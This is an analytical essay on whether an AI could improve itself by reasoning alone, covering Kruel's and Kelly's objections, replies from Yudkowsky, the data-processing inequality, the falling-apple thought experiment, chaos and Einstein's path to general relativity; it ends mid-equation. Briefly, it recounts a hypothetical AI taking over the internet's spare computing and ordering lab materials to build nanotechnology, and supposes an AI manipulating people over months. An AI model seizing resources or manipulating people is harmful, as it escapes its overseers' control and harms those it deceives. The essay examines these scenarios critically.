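# Can intelligence improve itself by thinking alone? Unknown unknowns, experiment and recursive self-improvement

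## The argument and the reply to it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improvement to a system also makes the system better at producing the next one. The usual example is an AI that designs a slightly better AI, which designs a better one still. The idea dates from the 1960s, and much of the argument about it is over how much experiment the process would need. Some people think a capable enough mind could make most of the improvements by reasoning from the information it already has, while others think it would spend most of its time waiting for experimental results.

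Two examples show where the argument and the reply differ. If someone shakes a coin in a sealed box, nobody outside can work out by thinking alone whether it shows heads. Even a genius would have to open the box or ask someone who had looked. The number 8,051, by contrast, determines its own two prime factors. Few people can name them on sight, but anyone can find them with pencil and paper, and a clever person finds them faster by noticing that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97. In principle, calculation alone can also find the factors of a thousand-digit product of two large primes, though it would take longer than any ordinary computer would last.

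The question about the coin is empirical, because its answer depends on how the world happens to be and can't be found without some observation. The question about the factors is logical, because its answer already follows from the information at hand and can be reached by computation or proof alone. Work on AI mixes the two kinds of question in a confusing way. What a program does with a given input is strictly speaking a logical question, since the answer follows from the code, even if the quickest known way to find out is to run the program for a month. Whether the program works on real patients or real weather is an empirical question.

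The statistician I. J. Good described runaway self-improvement in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, credits Good with the basic argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, uses Good's passage to define the term in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. The term now means recursive self-improvement that speeds up instead of fading out.

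Good treats designing a better machine as a task that requires only intellect, with no need to wait for anything else. He also leaves open where the new ideas come from, writing of the later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### Kruel's searchlight and Kelly's slow cells

Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, attacked the argument at that point in his 2011 post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*. The post begins with the remark Donald Rumsfeld made as US defense secretary about known unknowns and unknown unknowns. A known unknown is a question we can state but not yet answer, such as what the factors of a particular thousand-digit number are. An unknown unknown is a fact or idea that answers a question nobody has thought to ask. In the eleventh century, how to make a better transistor was such a question.

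Kruel's post is discursive. With the steps in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. A large gain in intelligence depends on ideas that are still unknown unknowns.
2. When it comes to ideas of that sort, intelligence relies on luck just as evolution does.
3. A smarter searcher sees further, but the next idea may also lie further off, and nobody has shown that sight improves faster than the distances grow.
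4. Learning everything by induction is possible only in theory, with unlimited computing power. A real system has to learn from its environment, and the environment gives feedback slowly.
5. So a gain in intelligence is no assurance that the next gain will come sooner, and there is no good reason to expect an explosion.

The third premise is the best part of the post. Kruel calls intelligence a searchlight for unknown unknowns and asks whether its reach grows faster than the gaps between discoveries. The answer determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose each discovery doubles the speed of the search. If each gap is 1.5 times as wide as the last, each discovery takes three quarters as long as the one before, and even an endless series of discoveries takes only four times as long as the first. If each gap is three times as wide as the last, each discovery takes 1.5 times as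 long as the one before, and progress slows even though the searcher keeps getting smarter. Kruel has no figures for either rate. Economists study the widening of the gaps as diminishing returns to research, but in 2011 Kruel could only say that the favourable case was an assumption. That is a fair objection to treating an intelligence explosion as certain, but it gives much less support to the post's stronger claim that the probability is not easily above 1%.

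The luck premise is weaker. Kruel grants that intelligence, unlike evolution, has goals, thinks ahead, jumps across gaps where every intermediate step would be worse, runs experiments directly and copies solutions from others, but says that both still depend on "dumb luck" for genuine novelty. However, a searcher who can discard most of the bad tries before making them needs less luck. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that an explosion is possible, cites an estimate that natural selection went through something like 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms before it arrived at humans. Human engineers have had a tiny fraction of the time evolution had, yet they have beaten nature in some areas. Wheeled vehicles outrun cheetahs, and the Saturn V rocket outflies falcons.

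Kruel chose different comparisons, noting that an eagle can lift more than three quarters of its body weight and snatch that load off a mountain slope, and that no aircraft maneuvers as well as a dragonfly. One reader replied that small bodies are always stronger for their weight than large ones, whoever designed them, which somewhat weakens the eagle example. I would not trust either list very far, since anyone can choose comparisons that favor their side.

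Kruel also asks, "Can intelligence be effectively applied to itself at all?" Many people cannot cope with the complexity of a worm's brain, so Kruel doubts that a mind could cope with its own. But evolution produced human brains through mutation, recombination and selection without understanding anything, so a designer does not need to understand a mind fully to improve it. Yudkowsky points out that evolution, after producing *Homo erectus*, could not use *Homo erectus* to work on the next change to the genome. An AI could use its improved intelligence to work on its next improvement. However, evolution had to try out every variant, and the unfit ones died. The example of evolution therefore removes this worry but makes Kruel's fourth premise, about slow feedback, look more important.

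Kruel asked in the post why nobody had seen an algorithm teach itself chess from the rules alone. The program AlphaZero later did so and reached superhuman strength. Chess is an easy case, because a computer can quickly play a game to the end and check who won.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made the point about waiting in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, three years before Kruel did. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was criticizing a scenario in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how to design proteins a few hours later, emails orders to peptide laboratories and receives the ingredients for nanotechnology by courier in two days. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared.

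He argues that nobody will find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the papers do not contain the answer. Finding it requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years, and thinking faster does not speed up a cell's metabolism. Similarly, he argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He does not think simulation avoids the problem, since somebody has to check the simulated cell against a real one, at the real one's pace.

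Kelly makes two independent claims, that thought cannot supply data nobody has collected and that the data will be slow to come. The first is a matter of principle, but the speed of data collection varies from field to field, and Kelly's examples come from two of the slowest. He also grants that AI would speed up science and ask questions no human would ask. In a later piece, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he puts the position more mildly, saying that intelligence is necessary but that data, experience and persistence are needed too.

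Sarah Constantin gives the engineer's version of the argument in *Rethinking AI*. She thinks papers, manuals and diagrams do not capture enough of the relevant information for an AI to invent things that work on the first try. This is harder to dismiss than Kelly's point about colliders because it applies to ordinary workshops.

### The reply

The fullest direct answer to Kelly is the essay *Think Twice* (2013). Combined with Yudkowsky's paper, it gives a counterargument that can also be broken into premises.

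1. Existing data hold far more than people have drawn from them.
2. Where new data are necessary, a better thinker needs fewer observations, because it chooses more telling experiments and finds faster ways to run them.
3. A missing concept is not a missing observation. A mind can invent one.
4. So the delays in the history of science reflect human limits more than limits of the world, and a much better thinker would face far shorter ones.

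*Think Twice* supports its first premise with historical examples. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old and were widespread by about 1280, but nobody saw a cell through a microscope until the 1660s. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device of about thirty bronze gears that showed the positions of the sun, moon and planets, dates from around 100 BC, and more than 1,400 years passed before anyone built gearing as complex. The essay also cites inoculation against smallpox, but its dates are inconsistent. It places the Indian text in the eighth century, then counts 2,550 years from the text to the vaccine of 1796, which would date the text to about 750 BC.

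These cases show that people can have all the pieces for centuries and not put them together. But they fit Kruel's view about as well. Plenty of intelligent Romans watched smoke rise and none thought of a balloon, which is what one would expect if intelligence is poor at finding unknown unknowns. The essay's conclusion also requires that a much better mind would have thought of it, which is the point in dispute. The examples also rely partly on hindsight. We know about the balloon because somebody eventually built one and it flew.

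The essay's other evidence is about face recognition. In one study, half the respondents recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, which takes about 168 bits to specify. The neuroscientist Pawan Sinha found that people could recognise 75% of the face images in a mixed set at 12 by 14 pixels. *Think Twice* concludes that breakthroughs in science might need less information than we suppose. But the people who recognised Napoleon already knew what he looked like. The 168 bits picked him out from faces in their memory, and would have been useless to someone who had never heard of him. The result supports the narrower claim that someone who already has the right hypothesis needs little new data to recognise that it is right.

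The second premise is stronger. *Think Twice* names four ways to speed up experimental work: run experiments faster, run them more efficiently, run many in parallel, and choose the useful ones. It describes a laboratory robot that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 nanolitres of each. It also suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn.

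That last figure can hold when each experiment splits the remaining possibilities in half. Ten experiments with yes-or-no results have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of outcomes, enough to single out one possibility among a thousand. Someone looking for the temperature at which a reaction starts, on a scale of a thousand steps, can do this by always testing the middle of the remaining range. Someone who starts at the bottom and goes up one step at a time may need hundreds of tests. Halving is not possible when the problem is to find which one of a thousand compounds kills a certain bacterium and the compounds cannot be mixed, because each test rules out only one compound. Unless the chemist already has some reason to favour a few of them, a genius will need as many tests as anyone else, about five hundred on average.

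Running experiments side by side doesn't make each one faster. A study of how mice age takes a mouse's lifetime whether it uses ten mice or ten thousand. *Think Twice* proposes artificial chemical networks that would run faster than a cell's own metabolism, and suggests that curing the damage of ageing may not require complete knowledge of the cell. Both suggestions may be right, but somebody would still have to check the fast networks against slower cells. *Think Twice* itself says that physical experiments will be necessary to verify its models, so on that point it largely agrees with Kelly.

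Yudkowsky admits more openly than *Think Twice* does that Kelly is right about some fields. High-energy physicists have to wait for accelerators, and astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". In mathematics, at the other extreme, thinking speed is nearly the only limit. To judge where the rest of science falls, he notes that most laboratories close at night. If instruments were scarce, people wouldn't leave them idle, just as they don't leave large telescopes idle. The argument is neat, but he doesn't mention that cultures in a biology lab keep growing in their incubators after the staff go home, so a lab that is closed for the night may still be in full use.

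Yudkowsky pictures the fast thinker as a whole civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection. It draws every inference it can from each bit of data it receives and plans the quickest route to better tools. In a footnote, he imagines it complaining that it waited twenty thousand subjective years for some custom-made proteins, while four days passed outside. He accepts that it would have to wait, but thinks the waits may add up to little human time because he sees short routes from thought to faster tools. For example, if a mind can predict protein structure by thinking alone, he expects molecular nanotechnology to follow soon after. The large stock of data already gathered would also help. By his estimate, a superintelligence would need very little data, only a few video frames of a falling apple for a good part of physics.

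The third premise, about missing concepts, is a direct reply to Kruel. *Think Twice* offers the scientific method as an example of an idea that made every later observation more useful, and asks whether better thinkers could find more ideas of that kind, which nobody can rule out. Yudkowsky goes further and uses unknown unknowns to argue for the opposite conclusion to Kruel's. He reasons that the possibilities nobody has thought of will include both good and bad ones, but a rational agent will take up only the good ones, so ignorance about what is possible should raise our estimate of what a smarter agent can do.

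Yudkowsky acknowledges that an appeal to returns nobody can foresee looks impossible to refute, and that an argument no evidence could refute is insensitive to reality. He insists that his case does not depend on such an appeal. Kruel uses unknown unknowns to argue the opposite side, but his argument has the same defect, since one can always suppose that the next great idea is too far off to reach. Past discoveries are a better guide, because one can at least check which ideas and data people had, and when.

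### What information theory rules out

Kelly's claim of principle, that thought cannot supply data nobody has collected, has an exact counterpart in information theory. Write H(X) for the uncertainty about some quantity X, in bits, and H(X|Y) for the uncertainty that remains once one knows Y. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is then the amount that Y reveals about X. The data-processing inequality concerns a chain X → Y → Z, in which X affects Z only through Y. For any such chain,

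I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

A reasoner's conclusion can never carry more information about a fact than all the reasoner's evidence does. Yao Xie, in lecture notes for a Duke University course, summarizes the theorem as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

The proof takes two lines. One can split the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two ways:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

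Z depends on X only through Y, so Z adds no information about X once Y is known, and the second term on the left is zero. The second term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). The two are equal when I(X;Y|Z) = 0, which means the conclusion keeps all the evidence's information about X.

The result of a fair coin toss holds one bit. If the box is sealed and there is no witness, Y is independent of the toss, so I(X;Y) is zero and any conclusion drawn from Y also carries zero bits about the toss. If a witness looked and reports correctly nine times in ten, the report carries about 0.53 bits, and no analysis of the report can extract more. A second witness could add information, but that would be a new observation.

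The inequality does not prevent a person from working out the factors of 8,051 by thinking alone. The number leaves no uncertainty about its factors, so a person who has the number already has, in this sense, all the information about them, but may still not know what they are. The standard theory does not capture this difference because it places no limit on the reasoner's computing power.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to an observer with limited computation. The observer may predict Y using only a restricted family of methods, called V, and the usable information in X is how much seeing X improves the best prediction V allows. The paper gives the example of an encrypted message. Someone with the public key and unlimited computing power could recover the text, so the encrypted and plain versions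 carry the same Shannon information about the sender's plans. But a reader who cannot break the code gets almost no usable information from the encrypted version and a great deal from the plain one, so decryption creates usable information for that reader.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the same measure to testing datasets, says there is no violation, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The second description is safer, because the theorem is about I and usable information is a different quantity. Xu and colleagues' result would not help anyone with the sealed box.

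Even purely logical questions differ greatly in how much there is to gain by computing. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on rows of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1. A fixed rule set each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The models saw the first row and had to predict the row 48 steps later, which the first row and the rule fully determine. With rule 15, the models mastered the task almost at once, and there was little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress, and the output might as well have been random. With rule 54, they kept improving as they received more computing power, and learned real structure along the way. The three rules are about equally short, so their length gives no reason to expect such different results.

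The inequality supports Kelly's claim of principle that thought alone yields no new information about the world. It is also consistent with the first premise of the reply, because it limits how much can be learned from existing data but does not show how much of that has been learned so far. A scientific archive might resemble the encrypted message, which contains an answer nobody can read, or it might resemble the sealed box. Nor does the inequality rule out gains from choosing better experiments, since a new experiment changes Y. New concepts are a harder case. The inequality does not rule out inventing hypotheses without new data, but a mind can invent a great many, and when several fit the existing data equally well, more thinking about that data will not reveal which one is true.

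A reasoner can catch some errors by calculating, but others require observation. Someone who guesses that 8,051 is 81 × 99 can multiply, get 8,019, and see that the guess is wrong. The multiplication is a verifier, a procedure that checks a proposed answer, and it needs no information from outside the room. Someone who guesses that the coin shows heads can't check until the lid comes off the box. Both checks provide external feedback, a signal that can show a reasoner is wrong and that doesn't come from the reasoner's current beliefs. The multiplication takes a few seconds, the coin check requires access to the box, and with Kelly's cells the feedback may take years. So when somebody credits a discovery to pure reasoning, or predicts that an AI will reason its way to a better AI, it is worth asking what feedback exposed the reasoner's errors, or would expose them.

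## A falling apple on video: how much physics a few pictures contain

In *That Alien Message*, a short story published online in 2008, Yudkowsky estimates that a few frames of a falling apple hold a good part of physics. He writes that a perfect reasoner watching through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might rank Newton's older theory higher, but Einstein's would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". One frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

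Nobody can run this test, but it is a useful extreme case. The reasoner has unlimited ability and almost no data, so anything it can't work out must be missing from the data.

Most of the story is about people, in a world where the average IQ is 140 on our scale. One day the stars begin to flicker, one star a second, in a pattern of bits. The pattern roughly repeats every 16,384 bits, and from regularities like this scientists work out that they are receiving a grid of 512 by 256 cells, with 32 bits in each. The message stops after about a month and a half. After years of analysis, scientists have two main theories. The grid is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes step by step under a fixed rule. Ten years later a second grid starts to arrive, and its first 128 bits rule out the automaton theory. The third grid shows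 how the objects accelerate, and scientists have to make major revisions to their physics. The fourth adds little, and the next three look much as everyone expected.

By the end, the humans stand for an AI and the senders for its slow-witted makers. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using what he saw efficiently. But a planet full of Einsteins worked for years without refuting the automaton theory, and new data refuted it in about two minutes. The scientists do have one check that needs no new grid. They show bright students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' models predict the other 224. This works because the students haven't seen those rows, so the data in them can still contradict the models.

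### Short laws and large pictures

The case for the claim starts with a prior, the weights an ideal reasoner would give to theories before seeing any evidence. The usual proposal is to give shorter theories more weight. Solomonoff induction, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, makes this proposal exact. *An Introduction to Induction from an AIT View* describes it as a combination of Bayesian reasoning and algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

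The method treats every theory as a computer program that prints a stream of observations. A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long gets a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), so a theory that takes ten more bits to write down starts out 1,024 times less likely. The probability of seeing data x is then

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs whose output begins with x. When new data arrive, the reasoner drops every program that printed something else and predicts with the rest. No computer can do this exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has gone quiet will ever print its next bit. Yudkowsky uses it only as a picture of the upper limit.

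He also accepts that, on average, one more bit of data cannot eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. In an earlier essay, *Einstein's Arrogance*, he calculates that it takes about 27 bits of evidence to single out one theory among 100 million, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. A photograph contains far more data than that. One reader who defended him guessed that general relativity would take less than a kilobyte to write down, and that a few images hold a couple of megabytes. On those figures, the images contain about two thousand times as many bits as the theory needs.

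The sum works only if the bits in the picture bear on the laws of physics, and very few of the bits in a video of a falling apple do. Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second, each 1,000 pixels by 1,000, with every pixel covering a millimetre of the scene. An apple released at the first frame falls about 5 millimetres by the second and another 16 by the third, and that difference of 11 millimetres is the only sign of acceleration. Detecting any acceleration needs at least three frames, and checking whether it is constant needs a fourth. The apple's position in each frame is two numbers of about ten bits each, so its motion over three frames comes to about 60 bits, out of the 72 million those frames hold at 24 bits a pixel. The reasoner also doesn't know how long a frame lasts or how wide a pixel is, so it can't convert its 11 pixels into metres per second squared.

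### What the camera did not record

The most detailed reply came in 2023 from a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, in a post on whether a superintelligence could deduce general relativity from a falling apple. Titotal grants that a clever enough observer could infer a solid, three-dimensional object from two frames if the apple turns slightly between them. Marks near the apple's middle would shift more than those near its edge, while some would vanish on one side and others appear on the opposite side. A third frame would add the idea of acceleration.

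After that, extra frames quickly become less useful because they are so alike. The twenty-first frame of a steady fall adds almost nothing to the first twenty. Extra resolution doesn't help either if the camera points at the wrong thing. As titotal points out, a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on does little better than a Game Boy camera.

The few facts the fall supplies fit many theories. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. The ground might pull on everything with the same constant force, or on some hidden property like electric charge. Perhaps things just accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's theory needs an attracting body outside the picture, some 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple and with its centre millions of times further off than anything in view. Some readers thought titotal made too much of this last point, since any sensible observer would suppose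 that the world continues beyond the frame. That seems right, because a planet is not a strange thing to add once a reasoner has thought of attraction between masses.

But it would still have to work out how gravity changes with distance. Readers pointed out that an inverse-square law is a natural guess in three dimensions, because the influence spreads over the surface of a growing sphere. The video cannot confirm this guess. Gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple nears the Earth, so after falling one metre the apple is slightly lower than it would be under a constant pull. The difference is about 50 nanometres under an inverse-square law and about 80 under an inverse-cube law, both less than a ten-thousandth of a pixel.

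Two apples in the same shot make matters worse for Newton. They fall side by side at the same rate and show no sign of attracting each other, which on its face counts against the theory. In fact they do attract each other, but far too weakly to see. Several of titotal's figures here are wrong, so it is worth redoing the sum. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, the force is

F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

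Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². The post gives 2 × 10⁻¹², apparently because it left out the division. In ten seconds each apple would move ½at², or about 1.3 nanometres, roughly the width of a dozen atoms rather than the one atom given in the post. Alone in empty space, the two apples would meet after about 30 hours instead of five days.

None of this helps the AI. On the webcam above, 1.3 nanometres is about a millionth of a pixel, and an apple that fell for ten seconds would drop nearly half a kilometre. Between the first and third frames, the apples' attraction to each other moves each one less than a thousandth of an atom's width.

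A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, by titotal's estimate, which is roughly seven billion times the gravitational force between the apples. Averaging over millions of videos might cancel out the wind, but two apples side by side also change the flow of air around them. If that tends to draw them together, averaging will preserve the effect and the AI will mistake it for gravity. Telling the two apart would require an experiment, such as removing the air or changing the masses.

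Henry Cavendish did such an experiment in 1798. He hung small lead balls of about 0.7 kg from the ends of a rod on a thin wire, and placed balls of about 160 kg some 23 centimetres from them. The pull on each small ball was about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ newtons, more than fifty thousand times the pull between the apples but still much weaker than the push of a breeze, so he enclosed the apparatus and watched it through telescopes from outside the room. The post says the rod turned by 50 millionths of a degree, which is much too little. A thin wire resists twisting so weakly that the rod's ends moved by several millimetres, which a webcam could have recorded. The apple video is limited less by the camera than by the scene, which nobody had arranged to make the force between small objects visible.

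The blade of grass is no more informative, because how far it bends depends on its weight, thickness and stiffness, and the stiffness depends on water pressure inside cells that the camera can't resolve. Many combinations of these would give the same curve. Einstein's and Newton's theories of gravity differ by about one part in a billion at the Earth's surface, and it took observations of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing the sun to choose between them.

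The post ends by revealing that its pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, and titotal says that the code behind them contains neither theory of gravity. Readers objected that somebody must have made the pictures, and that a universe able to produce apples, or people who draw them, must have rather special laws. The objection is ingenious, but nobody in the discussion spelled out the very long chain of inference from "somebody drew this" to the curvature of spacetime.

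### What else is in the picture

The best replies relied on details in the pictures other than the fall itself. Shadows show where the light comes from. Water drops on the apple bend light, and the colour of the sky depends on how air scatters it. One reader proposed that the AI might derive the equations of electromagnetism from such effects, and then relativity from those equations. In the comments on the original story, others had listed what a video of a falling rock might reveal, including the density of the air and the workings of the camera.

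This is a better argument than the one about acceleration, because a picture holds millions of bits about light and only a few dozen about the fall. But the camera discards most of what a physicist would want. It records three numbers for each point, for red, green and blue, and many different spectra produce the same three numbers, so the spectral lines that reveal which elements are present are lost. Another commenter noted that to learn what dropping does to a rock, a reasoner also needs to see a rock that nobody dropped.

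Before any of this, the AI has to turn a file of ones and zeros into a picture, which titotal assumes it can. In *Contest: An Alien Message*, a 2022 LessWrong puzzle, people had two weeks to decode a file that came without explanation, and they did it in two days. One of them noticed that some numbers were half of an earlier number, then found the rule behind them. Another reader complained that the encoding was trivial because the file was just a list of numbers in a standard computer format.

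A harder puzzle disguised a photograph as the output of an alien sensor. One solver worked out that every seventh bit was an error check, that each pixel took up 24 bits, and that each pixel recorded only one colour. The solver recovered a recognisable picture of a bismuth crystal, but already knew about error checks and camera filters. At one stage, the solver estimated that the shortest possible description of the file would take about 742,000 bytes, of which 465,000 encoded random noise added by the puzzle's maker. The solver also saw no way to shorten the description by describing the crystal itself. Most of the file was of no use for learning about bismuth, let alone physics.

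Another reply is that the prior counts against Yudkowsky. The laws of physics may fit in a kilobyte, but they don't predict any pixels on their own. A program that uses them to print the video must also specify a planet, an apple, a light, a camera and where the camera is pointing. Solomonoff's method weights programs by total length, and a bit describing the scene counts as much as a bit describing the laws. A program with clumsier laws can therefore get more weight if it makes the scene easier to describe. For example, a program that moves a red patch down the screen by fixed steps needs no planet. The reader who gave the kilobyte estimate answered that the scene might fit in a megabyte, which would still be short enough. Nobody knows the real figure. Even if it is that small, the whole program has to outweigh all the shorter programs that print the same few frames, and with so little video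 there will be many of them.

### A theory on the list and a theory with evidence

Much of the disagreement is about what "under consideration" means. In titotal's reading, Yudkowsky means that the AI would have grounds to think Newton's theory very probable after three frames, and Einstein's fairly probable after one frame of the apple and one of grass. Merely writing down the equations would not count on this reading, since a monkey at a typewriter could do that. Yudkowsky himself wrote only that general relativity would be on the list of candidates.

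The claim holds if it is only about which theories are on the list, although the apple has little to do with that. Solomonoff's reasoner gives some weight to every theory that a program can express, so its list includes general relativity before it sees any video. A more realistic mind would keep a shorter list, but it might still arrive at the theory by exploring mathematics. As the story points out, Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein needed it. Some readers argued that Einstein's theory might even count as simpler than Newton's. Its central equation can be written as G = 8πT, which is very short for someone who already knows curved geometry well, though it is hard to calculate with. In reply, titotal conceded that the theory could be simpler for someone who knew about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, as Einstein did, but three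 pictures of an apple show neither.

The three-frame claim fails if it is read as a claim about belief. The frames are equally likely under Newton's theory, Einstein's theory and a plain constant pull, so they can't change the odds between the three. By the data-processing inequality, more thinking about the frames can't change those odds either. One sympathetic commenter said he was not defending the three-frame claim and didn't think anything important depended on it.

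An intermediate reading is that the AI singles out general relativity from the many candidate theories and gives it special attention. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky argues that merely locating the right theory takes about as many bits of evidence as the theory is complex, so Einstein must have had strong evidence by the time he wrote down his equations. By this standard, an 8,000-bit theory needs thousands of relevant bits, and the apple's motion supplies about sixty. The economist Robin Hanson objected that most theorists who feel sure they are right are wrong, and that Einstein could have worked the same way they did and been lucky. Luck can also put the correct theory on a list, but someone who got it there by luck can't tell that it's the correct one.

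A good list of candidate theories is still useful. About ten well-chosen bits of data would be enough to identify general relativity among a thousand candidates, and one night at a telescope might provide them.

Computing power also limits inference, although Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner is by definition free of this limit. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a pseudonymous computer scientist's follow-up to titotal's post, argues that a real machine would infer far less than its data determine. For example, a map determines the shortest route through two hundred cities, but a computer that tried every route would not finish within the lifetime of the universe. With cleverer methods, however, mathematicians have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities.

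### When no measurement is precise enough

The right apparatus could measure the force that the apple video didn't show, but no apparatus would be good enough to answer some questions about the future. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, explain why with chaos theory. A system is chaotic if small errors in what we know about it grow exponentially. A forecast that starts from a slightly wrong measurement of such a system soon becomes worthless, even with the right laws and unlimited computing power. The paper is responding to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that nothing would be uncertain for an intelligence that knew every force and every position in nature.

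If the error at the start is δ₀ and it grows at a rate λ, then after a time t it is δ₀e^(λt). The forecast fails when the error reaches some size Δ that makes it useless, which happens at

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The precision of the measurement appears only inside the logarithm, so large gains in precision buy small gains in time.

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every day, and the forecast is useless once its error is as large as the thing it is meant to predict. With instruments accurate to one part in a thousand, the forecast lasts ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Each doubling of precision adds one day, so instruments accurate to one part in a million extend the forecast to twenty days. Nine-digit accuracy, which Heninger and Johnson cite for the magnetic moment of the electron, would extend it to thirty, but forecasters would need that accuracy for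 every reading of wind and temperature in the atmosphere.

Quantum mechanics prevents the uncertainty from shrinking below the scale of atoms. In the imaginary system, an error the width of an atom would grow to a kilometre in about 43 days. In the real atmosphere, errors grow at different rates on different scales. Heninger and Johnson estimate that detailed simulations are useful for about ten days, after which the historical averages for a place are a better guide.

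Those averages show that chaos does not make everything unpredictable. Nobody can know in March whether it will rain in Madrid on 10 August, but it probably won't, because August there is usually dry. Heninger and Johnson expect that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. But in some systems, they add, the statistics themselves drift unpredictably, and they think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important parts of human behaviour impossible to forecast. If so, an AI that planned to manipulate people over many months would face the same logarithmic limit on how far ahead it could predict.

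It could avoid much of the problem by taking new measurements. In the imaginary weather system, a forecaster who takes new readings every morning with instruments accurate to one part in a thousand starts each day with an error no larger than that, and the error only doubles by the next morning. Someone forecasting a whole month from a single set of readings would need instruments about a million times more accurate to do it at all.

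## General relativity: a theory reached mostly by thought

Albert Einstein arrived at general relativity in November 1915, after eight years of thought experiments and mathematics, with almost no new data. He had much more evidence than three frames of a falling apple, but very little by the standards of most science. General relativity is probably the best historical case for the view that reasoning can substitute for experiment.

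Three observations mattered most:

- All bodies fall at the same rate, whatever their weight or material. Physicists had confirmed this to about one part in a billion, according to Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, a paper on whether AI could have made Einstein's discovery.
- Light travels at the same speed for every observer. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled, and found no sign of it.
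- Mercury's orbit slowly turns. Its closest point to the sun moves round by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain. At that rate the extra drift takes three million years to go once round the sun.

Most astronomers did not think Mercury's drift meant that Newton's theory was wrong. Urbain Le Verrier had explained oddities in the orbit of Uranus by assuming that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune very close to where he said it would be. He later explained Mercury's drift in the same way, by proposing a planet near the sun that astronomers called Vulcan, but Vulcan does not exist. Astronomers needed telescope observations to learn that the same reasoning had worked for Uranus but not for Mercury.

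### From a falling man to the field equations

In 1907 Einstein was writing a review of special relativity, his 1905 theory. Newton's theory of gravity did not fit with it, because Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, and under special relativity nothing can travel faster than light. Then Einstein had what he later called the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity.

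Acceleration can also imitate gravity. Suppose a rocket is speeding up a closed box through empty space, and someone inside lets go of a hammer and a feather. The floor reaches both at the same moment, just as if they had fallen together. Einstein proposed that no experiment inside a small box can distinguish this from gravity, which is the equivalence principle. It explained why all bodies fall equally fast, which was a coincidence in Newton's theory. It also implied effects that nobody had observed. A ray of light crossing the box appears to curve downwards, because the box speeds up while the light is on its way, so gravity should bend light too. Clocks should also run slower near a heavy body.

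By 1912 Einstein had realised that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, and he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help. They soon found equations close to the right ones but dropped them because they mistakenly thought the equations did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. In 1913 they published a different and much messier set, which historians call the Entwurf, or draft, after the paper's German title.

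The draft theory did badly on Mercury. Einstein and another friend, Michele Besso, worked out in 1913 that it accounted for only about 18 of the 43 arcseconds. Einstein kept it anyway. By the autumn of 1915 he had also found that it could not handle rotation, and that there was a hole in his proof that no other equations would do. He went back to the approach of 1912 and presented four papers in four weeks, while the mathematician David Hilbert worked on the same problem. The third paper gave the right drift for Mercury, and the fourth contained the final equations:

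Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ.

The left side describes how spacetime curves, and the right side describes the matter and energy that curve it. For a planet circling a star of mass M, the theory predicts that the orbit turns by an extra

Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

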